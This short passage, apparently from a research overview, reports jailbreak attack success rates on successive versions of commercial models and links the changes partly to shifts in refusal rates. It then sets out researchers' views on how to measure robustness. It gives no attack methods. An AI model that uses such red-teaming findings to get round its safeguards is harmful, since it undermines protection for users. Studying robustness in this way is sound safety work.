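Results for commercial models can also go out of date quickly because companies update the models, often without announcing it. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on the newer Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the next minor release. The rate rose partly because the newest model refused fewer requests, though for one kind of attack it was still higher when counting only the requests that the models answered.

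Some researchers see the lack of artificial limits as progress, because real attackers don't follow such limits either. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this is probably true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the strongest ones. They recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness, and not just demonstrate a danger, also study narrow problems with precise rules, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length.
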